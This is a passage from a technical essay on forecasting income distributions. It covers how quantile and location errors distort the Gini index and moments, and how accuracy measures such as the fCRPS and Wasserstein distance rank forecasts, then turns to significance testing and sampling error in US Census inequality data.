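On a grid of 99 percentiles, a tilt of 1.3 means an error of about 4.8 in the score. That is not extreme for a model whose other score ranges over about 23 in the earlier example of 59 years of nominal growth, but it doubles the 99th percentile and nearly triples the 99.9th. At the 10th percentile, even the worst row is off by only 8,800, because the gaps there shrink and can't fall below zero. This asymmetry probably explains why one benchmark VAR of Marcellino and colleagues had enormous errors at the 80th and 95th percentiles but not at the median.

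Errors in q that average zero still bias the forecast incomes. If the error at some rank is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the forecast gap there is on average exp(s²/2) times the true gap, which makes it 13% too wide for s = 0.5 and 65% too wide for s = 1.

### A wrong location

If the LQD is perfect but the forecast median is too high by c, so is every other income. The integral in the Gini formula stays the same while the mean becomes m + c, so the index falls from G to

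G × m / (m + c)

If the mean is 50,000 and the Gini index is 0.45, an error of 5,000 lowers the index to 0.409, and an error of −5,000 raises it to 0.500. An error of only about 340 moves the index by 0.003, the size of the US change between 2022 and 2023.

The coefficient of variation falls in the same proportion as the Gini index. If the incomes are lognormal, the quintile share ratio drops from about 11 to 8, since 5,000 is a large addition for the poorest fifth. The variance, skewness, kurtosis and interquartile range don't change, because they depend only on differences between incomes. A forecast can therefore get all four right and still be badly wrong about relative incomes.

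The median and the level of the LQD also have to agree. If all incomes grow by 5%, both should rise by 5%, but they may not if separate equations forecast them. In the lognormal example, if the median is right but q is 0.05 too high at every rank, all distances from the median are 5% too large and the Gini index is 0.444 instead of 0.428. If q is 0.17 too high, the 1st percentile is negative. Forecasting the median as a ratio to the level would avoid most of this problem.

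Huber and colleagues fix the location with the kind of rescaling that Petersen and Müller use, so that the quantile function starts at zero and ends at a known upper limit. A uniform error in q then cancels, but an error at the top also shifts all the lower quantiles. Suppose the limit is 500,000 and the true 99th percentile is 250,000, so that half the range from zero to the limit lies within the top 1%. If q is 0.2 too high there and correct elsewhere, the rescaling makes every income up to the 99th percentile 10% too low.

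### One Gini index from many draws

A Bayesian model produces many draws of the scores, each of which gives a candidate distribution. A forecaster who wants a single figure for an index can get it in three ways, which give different answers: average the densities and compute the index from the result, average the quantile functions and compute the index from that, or compute the index for each draw and average the values.

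Suppose every draw is lognormal with σ = 0.8, and the mean of log incomes, μ, varies across draws as a normal variable with standard deviation 0.2. The variance of log incomes under the averaged density is the average variance plus the variance of the means, or 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The averaged density is therefore lognormal with σ = √0.68, or about 0.825. Its Gini index is 0.440, compared with 0.428 for every draw, and its kurtosis is 39, compared with 34.

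Averaging the draws' quantile functions gives exp(μ₀ + 0.02 + 0.8z), where μ₀ is the average centre. This describes a lognormal with σ = 0.8 and incomes 2% higher than those of the central draw. Its Gini index is 0.428, the same as the average of the draws' Gini values.

A spread of 0.2 means the general level of incomes is uncertain by about 20%, which is a lot for a nowcast. The distortion shrinks with the square of the uncertainty, so at 3% it is about 0.0003, negligible next to yearly changes of 0.003. The distortion matters for long horizons and for models with many imprecisely estimated coefficients.

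The widening also occurs with distributions other than the lognormal. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that for a family of measures of spread, the spread of an averaged distribution equals the average spread of its components plus a term for their disagreement. The family includes the variance and half the average absolute difference between two incomes picked at random, which is Gm. For Gm, the disagreement D is the squared gap between each draw's cumulative distribution and the average one, integrated over incomes and averaged over draws.

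The quantile side follows from the Gini formula above. Its integral and the mean are both plain sums over the quantile function, so averaging quantile functions averages each of them. The result is an average of the draws' Gini indices in which draws with a higher mean income count for more. Both methods give the same overall mean, m̄, and therefore

G (averaged densities) = G (averaged quantile functions) + D/m̄

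Averaging the draws' Gini indices, quantile functions or densities gives three different answers if the draws differ in inequality as well as in mean. For two equally likely lognormal draws, one with σ = 0.8 and a mean of 45,000 and the other with σ = 0.9 and a mean of 55,000, the average of the Gini indices is 0.452. Averaging the quantile functions gives a Gini index of 0.454, which is higher because the more unequal draw also has the higher mean. Averaging the densities gives 0.456.

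Much of the literature on averaging concerns forecasts of a single number, where widening can help. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) finds that averaging densities tends to widen them, and links the success of averaged densities to individual forecasts often being too narrow. If two forecasters disagree about next year's inflation, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty about inflation, and the combined density should include it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that averaged densities may have several humps, while averaging the quantile functions of normal distributions always gives another normal. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022), on combining forecasts from neural networks, extends this result to any family whose members differ only in location and scale. The average of several draws of an income distribution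 should preserve their shape, because an extra hump would represent a group of households that appears in none of the draws.

Marcellino and colleagues obtain their point forecast of the distribution function by averaging across posterior draws. Taken literally, this averages cumulative distributions, which is the same as averaging densities, and any Gini index computed from that average is too high by D/m̄. Chang and Schorfheide (2024), in *On the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks on Income and Consumption Heterogeneity*, instead turn each draw of their coefficients into a density, compute percentiles and inequality measures from it, and report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of those values across draws. This also gives a range for the Gini index, which an averaged curve cannot provide, but the reported Gini index may not match the Gini index of the reported curve. The best average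 depends partly on the accuracy measure.

### Skewness, kurtosis and the richest few

The moments are integrals of powers of income, so the highest incomes dominate them. The next table again uses lognormal incomes with σ = 0.8 and a mean of 50,000, and excludes all households with incomes above an upper limit.

| Upper limit | Households removed | Gini index | Skewness | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
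| 250,000 | 1 in 126 | 0.408 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.425 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 59,000 | 0.428 | 3.5 | 26 |
| None | None | 0.428 | 3.7 | 34 |

Removing the top one in 1,900 households cuts the kurtosis by more than half but barely changes the Gini index. In a survey of 90,000 households, only one or two would have incomes above a million, yet including them raises the kurtosis from 26 to 34. A grid of ranks that stops at the 99th percentile contains no information about these households, so the forecaster has to assume a shape for the top 1%, and that assumption mostly determines the forecast kurtosis.

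Real top incomes may have a heavier tail than a lognormal distribution. If the share of households above x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵃ, as in a Pareto distribution, the average of Xᵏ is finite only for k below a. With a = 2.5, the mean and variance are finite but the skewness and kurtosis are infinite. Sample skewness and kurtosis are still finite, but they tend to grow with sample size. Huber and colleagues give the possibility of infinite moments as one reason not to put moments directly into a VAR. The same problem affects moments computed afterwards from a forecast curve.

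The limit is often chosen to suit the data rather than for economic reasons. US survey files replace very high values with a ceiling, a practice called top-coding, and the ceilings have changed several times. Huber and colleagues therefore cut every quarter's distribution at the lowest ceiling, which for earnings is slightly more than twice GDP per head. They accept that this leaves out the top, so their Gini index measures inequality only among workers below the cut. Chang and Schorfheide keep the top-coded records and adjust the likelihood for them. *Functional Principal Component Analysis for Cointegrated Functional Time Series* (2020) models US weekly earnings between 75.36 and 1,823.94 in every month. When earnings grow, a fixed monetary limit excludes a growing share of workers, which lowers measured skewness for no economic reason.

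### Income on another scale

Marcellino and colleagues don't model income in dollars. They divide each household's income by two-thirds of GDP per head, which gives a ratio y, and then take the inverse hyperbolic sine:

x = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

The transformed value x is close to y when y is small and close to ln(2y) when y is large, so the transformation compresses high incomes much as a logarithm does. It also works for zero and negative incomes.

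The features of x are not the features of income. If GDP per head is 75,000, so that the divisor is 50,000, the lognormal example becomes:

| Feature | Income in money | Transformed income x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99th percentile divided by median | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Gini index | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| Skewness | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Kurtosis | 34 | 4.2 |

Both columns describe the same households, so an error of 0.02 in the Gini index of x corresponds to a different error in the index that the Census Bureau publishes. No fixed factor converts one error into the other.

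Quantiles are easy to convert because the transformation preserves ranks. The income at rank τ is 50,000 × sinh(x), where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and x is the transformed quantile at that rank. To correct for the stretching of the scale, the density of income is the density of x divided by 50,000√(y² + 1), where y = sinh(x). Chang and Schorfheide undo their transformation in this way before plotting densities. Moments and the Gini index cannot be converted directly, so the forecaster must first convert the whole quantile function and then compute them from it.

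This conversion adds a second exponential to the one that turns q into gaps between incomes. If every x is 0.1 too high, incomes near zero come out about 5,000 too high, the 10th percentile 5,200 and the 99th percentile 25,000. A uniform error in x therefore shifts poor households' incomes by roughly a fixed amount and rich households' incomes by roughly a fixed percentage. Converting ratios to dollars, the last step, requires an estimate of GDP per head for the year. If that estimate is 2% too high, every forecast income is also 2% too high, but the Gini index is unaffected.

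## How is the accuracy of a forecast distribution judged?

When the survey data are published, forecasters can compare the forecast income distribution with the observed one. The two can differ in many ways, and accuracy measures weight these differences so differently that the best model often depends on the measure used. Below, F is the forecast cumulative distribution and G the observed one, with densities f and g and quantile functions Q_F and Q_G.

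### Five households

Suppose five households have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, in thousands, and the forecast was 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the mean | m_F − m_G | 0 |
| Error of the Gini index | forecast − observed | −0.02 (0.38 instead of 0.40) |
| Error of the variance | forecast − observed | −200 (800 instead of 1,000) |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | ∫ g log(g/f) dx | infinite |
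| Hellinger distance | √(½ ∫ (√f − √g)² dx) | 0.63 |
| fCRPS | ∫ (F − G)² dx | 0.8 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | ∫ \|Q_F − Q_G\| dτ | 4 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | √(∫ (Q_F − Q_G)² dτ) | 6.3 |

De Polis and colleagues use the functional continuous ranked probability score, or *fCRPS*, for British incomes. If income x is taken as the poverty line, F(x) − G(x) is the error in the forecast poverty rate. The fCRPS adds up the squares of these errors over all possible lines. In the example, F and G differ in two places. For poverty lines between 40 and 50, the forecast has 60% of households below the line and the survey has 80%. For lines between 90 and 100, the shares are 100% and 80%. Each gap adds 0.2² × 10 = 0.4 to the score. Because the errors are squared, a model whose fCRPS is 1.5 times as high as another's typically makes errors only about 22% larger.

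The *Wasserstein distance* compares incomes at the same rank. *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020), a study of climate models, describes it as the effort needed to merge two distributions. Here two of the five households' incomes are off by 10, so incomes have to move by 4 on average.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* heavily penalises a forecast density that is too low where there are households. The divergence is infinite here because the forecast has no household at 40 or at 100. Swapping f and g makes it penalise forecasts that place households at incomes nobody has. Kokoszka and colleagues add the divergences in the two directions.

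Smoothing the incomes makes the divergence finite, but its size then depends on the amount of smoothing. If a normal curve with standard deviation h replaces each household, the richest household alone contributes about 10/h², which is 2.5 for h = 2 and 0.4 for h = 5. The choice of smoothing can also change which method scores better. On the XLK data of Kokoszka and colleagues, the LQD clearly beats Horta and Ziegelmann's method with one smoothing kernel, but its divergence is 35% higher than theirs with the other. The absolute gap between densities still favours the LQD, by 3%. De Polis and colleagues avoid the problem by building the observed cumulative distribution from a histogram, so that no model benefits from sharing a smoothing method with the data.

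The *Hellinger distance* runs from 0 to 1, so even a very bad forecast has a limited effect on an average. But it ignores how far away a misplaced household is. It would still be 0.63 if the forecast had put the two richest households at 5,000 and 9,000 instead of 50 and 90.

The Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence stay the same when both distributions are transformed to another income scale, such as the inverse hyperbolic sine. The fCRPS and the Wasserstein distances change, so their values are not directly comparable between studies that measure income on different scales.

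### How much the top counts

A small error in a quantile changes the cumulative distribution by roughly that error times the density. For small errors, therefore,

fCRPS ≈ ∫ g(Q_G(τ)) [Q_F(τ) − Q_G(τ)]² dτ

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance with an extra weight, the density, which is low at high incomes. In the lognormal example with σ = 0.8, a 10% error at the 99th percentile counts 41 times as much as one at the median in the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. The ratio is 6.4 for the Wasserstein-1 distance and only 0.43 for the fCRPS. A model that misjudges the top 1% can therefore score well on the fCRPS but very badly on the Wasserstein-2 distance.

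*Errors by quantile* show where a forecast fails. The simplest is the squared error in money at a given rank. De Polis and colleagues report it for five ranks between the 5th and the 94th percentile and stop there because the survey top-codes higher incomes. Another is the quantile loss. For a forecast quantile q at rank τ and a household with income y, it is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

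The average pinball loss over households is lowest when q is the true quantile Q(τ). A small error raises this average by about ½ g(Q)(q − Q)², so the squared error is again weighted by the density g. In the lognormal example, an error of 1,000 raises the average loss nearly eight times as much at the 10th percentile as at the 90th.

For a feature θ, such as the Gini index or the kurtosis, the usual measure is the *root mean squared error* over n years:

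RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (θ̂ₜ − θₜ)²]

The RMSE penalises large errors more than proportionally and depends on no feature of the distribution except θ. In the five-household example, the RMSE of the mean and of the median would both be zero.

### From one household to all of them

The fCRPS comes from a measure for forecasts of a single number. If the outcome is y, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

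CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Now draw a household at random from G. Its income is at or below x with probability G(x), so at that x the expected squared gap is

G(F − 1)² + (1 − G)F² = F² − 2FG + G = (F − G)² + G(1 − G)

Adding this up over all incomes gives

E[CRPS(F, y)] = ∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx

The first term is the fCRPS. The second does not depend on the forecast, so both measures rank forecasts the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the two terms the divergence and the entropy. For incomes, the entropy is Gm from the previous section, the Gini index times the mean.

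In the example, the CRPS of the forecast is 14.8, 8.8, 6.8, 8.8 and 44.8 for the five households. The average is 16.8, the sum of an fCRPS of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.40 × 40 = 16. Halving the fCRPS would lower the average CRPS by only 2.4%, so the percentage improvement in one measure is a poor guide to the percentage improvement in the other.

### Which measures reward honesty

An accuracy measure is *proper* if forecasters cannot expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extend this idea to comparisons between a forecast distribution and a sample of observations. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the fCRPS, which they call the integrated quadratic distance, are proper for samples of any size. The Wasserstein and Hellinger distances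 are guaranteed to be proper only as the sample grows without limit.

In their simplest counterexample, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sample is a single observation. A forecast of the true distribution has an expected Wasserstein-1 distance of 1/3 from the observation. A forecast that puts everyone at 0.5 is far too narrow, yet it scores better, with an expected distance of 1/4. Under fCRPS the true distribution scores better, with an expected score of 1/6 compared with 1/4 for the narrow forecast. In simulations, narrow forecasts still had lower Wasserstein-1 distances for samples of up to 25. National income surveys interview tens of thousands of households, so the problem is negligible for the whole population, but it could matter for small regions or groups.

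Another reason Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend the fCRPS is that it has the same units as the data, responds to every feature of the distribution, and reduces to the absolute error when both distributions are single points. They found no other proper measure with all these properties.

### The best forecast depends on the measure

A forecaster who is unsure which distribution G the survey will show has to combine several candidates. At a given income x, the number a that minimises the expected value of (a − G(x))² is the average of the candidates' values of G(x). The average distribution therefore minimises the expected fCRPS. By the same argument at each rank, the average quantile function minimises the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

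Suppose there is an equal chance that the five incomes will be 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 or that each will be 50% higher, at 15, 30, 45, 60 and 150. The Gini index is 0.40 in both cases.

| Forecast | Gini index | Expected fCRPS | Expected squared Wasserstein-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the distributions | 0.422 | 1.1 | 312.5 |
| Average of the quantile functions | 0.400 | 2.0 | 162.5 |

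Each forecast scores clearly better on its own measure. A forecaster who wants the lowest fCRPS has to publish a distribution with a Gini index of 0.422 even when certain that the index will be 0.40. Averaging densities widened the distribution in the same way in the previous section, and here the widening improves the score on a proper measure. The fCRPS is proper for the income of a randomly drawn household, and a forecast of that income should include uncertainty about the general level of incomes. The Gini index needs its own forecast, which under RMSE should be the average of the candidates' indices.

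Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper measures may rank imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is. Evaluators should therefore choose a measure that suits the forecast's intended use before anyone sees the results. Errors at low incomes matter most for a forecast of poverty, while errors at high incomes matter most for a forecast of the richest fifth's income share.

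### Measuring only the tails

The overall fCRPS gives little information about the poor. In the results of De Polis and colleagues, the lowest fifth of the distribution accounts for about 7% of the main model's average fCRPS, the middle three-fifths for 68% and the top fifth for 26%. They therefore also report the three parts separately, using a weight ω inside the integral:

∫ ω (F − G)² dx

The weight ω is 1 at incomes below the forecast's own 20th percentile for the left tail, or above its 80th percentile for the right tail, and 0 elsewhere. The tail measures are improper because the forecast determines which errors count.

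To see why, suppose the poorest of five households will have an income of either 8 or 12, with equal probability. The honest forecast gives half of that household's weight to each income, so F is 0.1 between 8 and 12 and reaches 0.2 at 12. The left tail is then everything below 12. Whichever income occurs, F is off by 0.1 between 8 and 12, so the left-tail fCRPS is 0.1² × 4 = 0.04.

If the forecaster instead puts the poorest household at 0, F reaches 0.2 there, so the left tail ends at 0. Nobody has an income below 0, so the measured error is zero, and this forecast scores better than the honest one despite being wrong by at least 8. If the region were fixed in advance at incomes below 15, the honest forecast would still have an error of 0.04, while the false one would have an average error of 0.40.

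The same thing happens in the right tail, where a forecast that puts the richest household's income far too high leaves nothing to measure. Both tail measures can therefore favour models that exaggerate inequality. This can happen even if nobody games the measure, because each model's errors are added up over a different range of incomes. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues describe a similar failure. If the error in the mean is divided by the forecast's own variance, a forecaster can reduce the result by inflating the variance.

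Using the observed 20th percentile instead would not solve the problem. At an income x near the boundary, only outcomes with G(x) below 0.2 would count, so the best forecast would be the average of G(x) over those outcomes. This is lower than the average over all outcomes, so the measure would reward understating the number of poor households. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) gives the general rule that weights depending on the outcome encourage such hedging.

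The remedy is to fix a weight beforehand that depends only on x, which keeps the measure proper. Weather forecasters already do this. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) counts errors fully above a fixed threshold and ignores them below it. For incomes, the 20th and 80th percentiles of the last published distribution would work as thresholds, since forecasters know them in advance.

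### One failed year

Studies usually average a measure over all forecast years, so a single failed forecast can dominate the result. Marcellino and colleagues use 26 forecast years, from 1998 to 2023. One of their benchmarks, a Bayesian VAR, has an average quantile loss of 0.019 at the median but 126.8 at the 95th percentile. A loss of about 3,300 in one year could produce this higher average even if the other 25 forecasts were nearly perfect. The other benchmark, a VAR with a flat prior, which does not restrain its coefficients, has average losses of 4,408 at the 80th percentile and 11,962 at the 95th.

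The flat VAR looks much worse than the Bayesian VAR on some measures than on others. Its average loss at the 95th percentile is 94 times as high, its Kullback–Leibler divergence 6.7 times and its Hellinger distance only 1.9 times. The Hellinger ratio is smaller partly because the distance includes a square root and partly because it cannot exceed 1.

The flat VAR's RMSE is 27,196 for the interquartile range but only 0.055 for the variance, and these figures can't both describe the same forecast distributions. A distribution whose interquartile range is R has a variance of at least R²/8, so errors of that size in the range would imply errors of more than 90 million in the variance. The variance figure was probably computed from densities cut off at a maximum income, which would hide the model's failure.

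Averages like these are useful for showing that a model can break down, but they don't measure how well it forecasts in an ordinary year. Reporting the median loss and the loss in each year would separate the model's usual performance from its breakdowns.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even without a failed year, one model may beat another by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test compares two models' losses year by year. Let dₜ be the loss of model A minus the loss of model B in year t, and d̄ the average over n years. The test statistic is

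DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where V is the variance of dₜ, plus an allowance for correlation between years. If the models are equally accurate on average and n is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

With 25 to 30 yearly forecasts, the test misses most real differences of moderate size. Suppose n is 26, the years are independent, and B's average advantage is 0.2 standard deviations of dₜ, so that B wins in about 58% of years. The test would detect this advantage only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 200 years of forecasts. B would have to win in about 71% of years for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage with only 26 years.

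Correlation between years further reduces the information in the sample. If the correlation between one year's dₜ and the next is 0.3 and shrinks by the same factor with each additional year, 26 years contain about as much information as 14 independent ones. Twenty-six observations are also too few to estimate that correlation well. The four nowcasts made for each year concern the same distribution, so treating them as independent observations (n = 104) would make the result look far more certain than it is.

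If a model fails in one year, so that one dₜ is enormous and the rest are negligible, d̄ and its standard error are both about dₜ/n. DM is then close to 1 however large the failure, so the model's average loss can be thousands of times its rival's without the difference being significant.

De Polis and colleagues report p-values from this test that appear to be one-sided. In their 2026 results, a version of the model without macroeconomic data has a right-tail error 26% lower than the full model's, with a p-value of 0.998. In a one-sided test of whether the full model is better, a p-value this high is strong evidence that the simpler model is better, whereas in a two-sided test it would mean almost no difference. The flaw in the tail measure still applies to this comparison.

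Marcellino and colleagues report no significance tests for their US results. They give 14 accuracy measures at four dates in the year, or 56 comparisons for any two models. If the two models were equally accurate, tests at the 5% level would still find about three significant differences on average. Kokoszka and colleagues applied a test called the model confidence set to stock returns. It uses the same differences in losses and has the same difficulty with short samples, though they had far more forecasts than any study of yearly incomes.

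### Real-time and pseudo-real-time tests

A test on past years should give the model only what a forecaster could have known at the time. In a *real-time* test, the researcher uses the data as they stood on each forecast date, including early GDP estimates that the statistical office later revised. In a *pseudo-real-time* test, the researcher takes today's revised figures and removes those for later periods. A pseudo-real-time test is easier to run, because archives of old releases are often short, but it usually makes forecasts look more accurate than they would have been.

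Marcellino and colleagues run a pseudo-real-time test, with nowcasts in April, July, October and January. They assume the survey is released in March, but it did not come out until September, so their April and July nowcasts use data that were not yet available. They also scale incomes by GDP per head, which hides a source of error. If the forecast and the observed distribution both use the revised GDP figure, any error in the first estimate of GDP does not affect the comparison, though it would affect a forecast in dollars.

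De Polis and colleagues come closer to real conditions by adding each survey on the date of its first release and, from mid-2015, using the macroeconomic data as originally published. But their test runs from 1990 to 2022, so more than three-quarters of it still uses revised data. The distinction between original and revised data hardly matters for the stock returns that Kokoszka and colleagues use, because past share prices are rarely revised.

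Later information can also enter through the design of the model. If a researcher extracts the principal components from all 59 yearly distributions, a test forecast for 2008 uses patterns that partly reflect the years after 2008. The components, the number K, the amount of smoothing and the strength of any prior should come from data available on the forecast date. This is harder to ensure when choosing the indicators and the model, because researchers already know which years had recessions and which methods did well in earlier studies. Only forecasts published before the survey comes out fully avoid this problem.

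## How large are yearly changes in inequality compared with survey error?

In recent years, the US Gini index has never changed by more than 0.008 in a year, and some of that change is sampling error. A forecast error of 0.003 is therefore more than a third of the largest yearly change.

### The no-change forecast

The simplest forecast is that this year's index will equal the last one published. If the last published index is last year's, the forecast error equals the yearly change, which gives a scale for judging every other forecast. The table shows the official index for household income before tax, from *Income Gini Ratio for Households by Race of Householder, All Races*, a series in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

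| Income year | Gini index | Change | Change in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 0.470 | | |
| 2011 | 0.477 | +0.007 | |
| 2012 | 0.477 | 0 | |
| 2013 | 0.482 | +0.005 | Redesigned income questions |
| 2014 | 0.480 | −0.002 | |
| 2015 | 0.479 | −0.001 | |
| 2016 | 0.481 | +0.002 | |
| 2017 | 0.489 | +0.008 | New processing system |
| 2018 | 0.486 | −0.003 | |
| 2019 | 0.484 | −0.002 | Nonresponse starts to bias incomes |
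| 2020 | 0.488 | +0.004 | New population totals |
| 2021 | 0.494 | +0.006 | |
| 2022 | 0.488 | −0.006 | |
| 2023 | 0.485 | −0.003 | |
| 2024 | 0.488 | +0.003 | Revised population totals |

The no-change forecast has an RMSE of 0.0044 for 2011 to 2024 and 0.0039 for 1998 to 2023, the years on which Marcellino and colleagues test their model. Their errors are for the Gini index of transformed income, so they are not directly comparable with these figures.

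Until September of the year being estimated, the latest available index is from two years earlier. Using it as a no-change forecast gives an RMSE of 0.0057 for 2012 to 2024, which is a fair benchmark only for models that also lack the previous year's survey.

Contreras reports that the richest fifth of households received 52.4% of all income in 2025, the year covered by the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* (2026), and the poorest fifth received 3%. The richest fifth's share was 52.7% in 2021 and 52.1% in 2022, according to the Bureau's *Income in the United States* report for 2022 (Guzman and Kollar, 2023). The Gini index for 2025 is therefore probably close to 0.49.

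This scale applies only to income before tax. In 2022 the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th fell by 6.7% before tax. The Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025) shows that the after-tax ratio of top to bottom incomes rose by about 8% that year, while many pandemic tax credits and payments were expiring. Both figures come from the same survey, so sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A no-change forecast of after-tax inequality would have failed that year because of these expirations, which forecasters could have known about in advance. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law* (2026) reports that the after-tax ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile had reached 10.01 by 2025, the highest in 17 years of data.

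### Breaks in the series

The two largest rises after 2011, apart from the one in 2021, came in years when the survey itself changed. For 2013, the Census Bureau randomly assigned about 30,000 of its 98,000 addresses to redesigned income questions and the rest to the old ones, according to its *Changes in Methodology for the Current Population Survey*. The Congressional Research Service's *A Guide to Describing the Income Distribution* (2015), written before the Bureau switched to the new questions for its 2013 figures, gives a Gini index of 0.476 for that year, compared with 0.482 in the current series. On the old questions, the Gini index fell by 0.001 in 2013 instead of rising by 0.005.

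Part of the gap between 0.476 and 0.482 may be due to chance, because each group of addresses was smaller than the usual sample. If the standard error of the index is 0.002 for the full sample, scaling for sample size makes it about 0.0024 for the larger group and 0.0036 for the smaller one. The gap of 0.006 is then only 1.4 times its standard error of 0.0043. A forecaster who subtracts 0.006 from all later years to make the series consistent may add an error as large as the one they meant to correct.

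The rise of 0.008 in 2017, the largest in the table, coincides with a new system for processing the survey answers. Using the old questions for the 2013 change and leaving out 2017 lowers the RMSE of the no-change forecast from 0.0044 to 0.0037. The lower figure is a better measure of how much inequality changes in an ordinary year.

A far larger break occurred in the survey of 1993 incomes, when interviewers moved from paper to computers and could record earnings of up to $999,999 instead of $299,999. The index jumped from 0.433 to 0.454. This change accounts for a third of the sum of all squared yearly changes since 1967, so anyone who fits a model to the whole series could easily mistake it for an effect of the 1993 economy. One remedy is to add a variable that equals 0 before the break and 1 afterwards. But in a model of K scores, each break needs K extra coefficients, because new questions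 can change the whole curve. That is a lot to estimate from 59 yearly distributions.

In 2000 the sample grew from about 50,000 to 78,000 households, which should have cut standard errors by about a fifth. Income distributions from earlier years are therefore noisier, and a model should ideally give them less weight. With its report on 2022 incomes, the Bureau adopted a new price index for all years from 2000 onwards. This changed estimates of past growth in real incomes but not the Gini index.

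The British data used by De Polis and colleagues come from three successive surveys: the Family Expenditure Survey, the Expenditure and Food Survey from 2001, and the Living Costs and Food Survey from 2007. The highest incomes in the published records have also been capped since 2006. The cap and the 2007 change of survey came just before the financial crisis of 2008, so a model could attribute their effects to the recession. The researchers also had to reassemble calendar years from surveys organised by fiscal year.

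### Sampling error in the target

The published index would have been slightly different if the Census Bureau had sampled other addresses. The standard error, s, is the typical size of this difference. Since 2010 the Bureau has calculated standard errors for its income tables with replicate weights, which means it reweights the sample many times, as if it had drawn different addresses, and measures how much the estimate varies. The same method can give standard errors for most features of the distribution, and a forecaster should have these before testing a model on those features.

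The Census Bureau's significance tests show roughly how large the error in the Gini index is. The Bureau calls a change significant if it exceeds the 90% margin of error, or 1.645 standard errors. Guzman and Kollar describe the fall of 0.006 in 2022 as the first annual fall since 2007. The published index also fell in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019, by up to 0.003, but those falls evidently did not count as significant. The rise of 0.003 in 2024 was not significant either, according to the Bureau's *Income in the United States* for that year.

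The margin for a yearly change is therefore between 0.003 and 0.006, and the standard error of the change is between about 0.0018 and 0.0036. If successive samples are independent, the standard error of a single year's index is smaller by a factor of √2, which puts it between 0.0013 and 0.0026. The examples below use s = 0.002.

Let θ be the true index, e the sampling error and f the forecast. The survey shows θ + e, so the expected squared error that an evaluator measures is

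E[(f − θ − e)²] = E[(f − θ)²] + s² − 2E[(f − θ)e]

If the forecast error f − θ is independent of the sampling error, the last term is zero. The measured squared error then equals the squared error relative to the true index plus s², which no model can remove. A forecaster who knew the true index exactly would still have an RMSE of 0.002.

The no-change forecast contains two sampling errors, last year's and this year's, which together add 2s² to its squared error. With an RMSE of 0.0037, they account for 58% of the squared error, and the true index changes by only about 0.0024 in a typical year. The 58% is very imprecise because s is uncertain, and the possible standard errors above imply shares from a quarter to nearly all of the squared error.

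Sampling error also makes forecast improvements look smaller than they are. The no-change forecast has an error of about 0.0031 relative to the true index and a measured RMSE of 0.0037. A model that halves the error relative to the true index to 0.0016 has a measured RMSE of 0.0025, a reduction of only 32%. Even a perfect forecast of the true index would lower the measured RMSE by only 46%.

Averaging the index over several past years reduces noise but makes the forecast slower to follow real changes. If the true index follows a random walk with the variances above, the best weighted average of past values gives about two-thirds of the weight to last year. This average has an RMSE only 5% lower than that of the no-change forecast, so doing much better requires information from outside the series.

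When an evaluator compares two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, the term s² cancels. The difference between their squared errors is

(f₁ − θ)² − (f₂ − θ)² − 2e(f₁ − f₂)

If the errors are independent, the last term averages zero, so sampling error does not favour either forecast. But it also makes the difference vary more from year to year, which makes it even harder for a Diebold–Mariano test to detect a better model from 26 forecasts.

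Some measures are noisier than others. Guzman and Kollar found that the 1.2% fall in the Gini index in 2022 was statistically significant, but that the 3.5% fall in the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile, from 4.52 to 4.36, was not. Rounding can also add error. If the poorest fifth's share is published as 3.0%, the unrounded figure could be between 2.95% and 3.05%, which alone changes the quintile share ratio by up to 1.7% in either direction.

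European poverty rates also change little in most years. Eurostat's *Flash estimates of income inequalities* (2025) estimates that the EU poverty rate fell by 0.2 percentage points in 2023, which was not a significant change. Only 10 of the 27 member states had significant changes. Eurostat publishes these estimates as ranges because they come from a model. The model again predicts a survey result, and Eurostat concedes in its note on the 2025 estimates that its method cannot perfectly reproduce changes in EU-SILC.

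### Overlapping samples and missing households

Successive annual samples in the US Current Population Survey overlap. An address stays in the survey for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four, so about half of the addresses interviewed one March are due for interview again the next March. If one year's sample happens to include too many very rich households, some of them will probably still be in the sample a year later. The sampling errors of the two years are therefore positively correlated, with correlation ρ.

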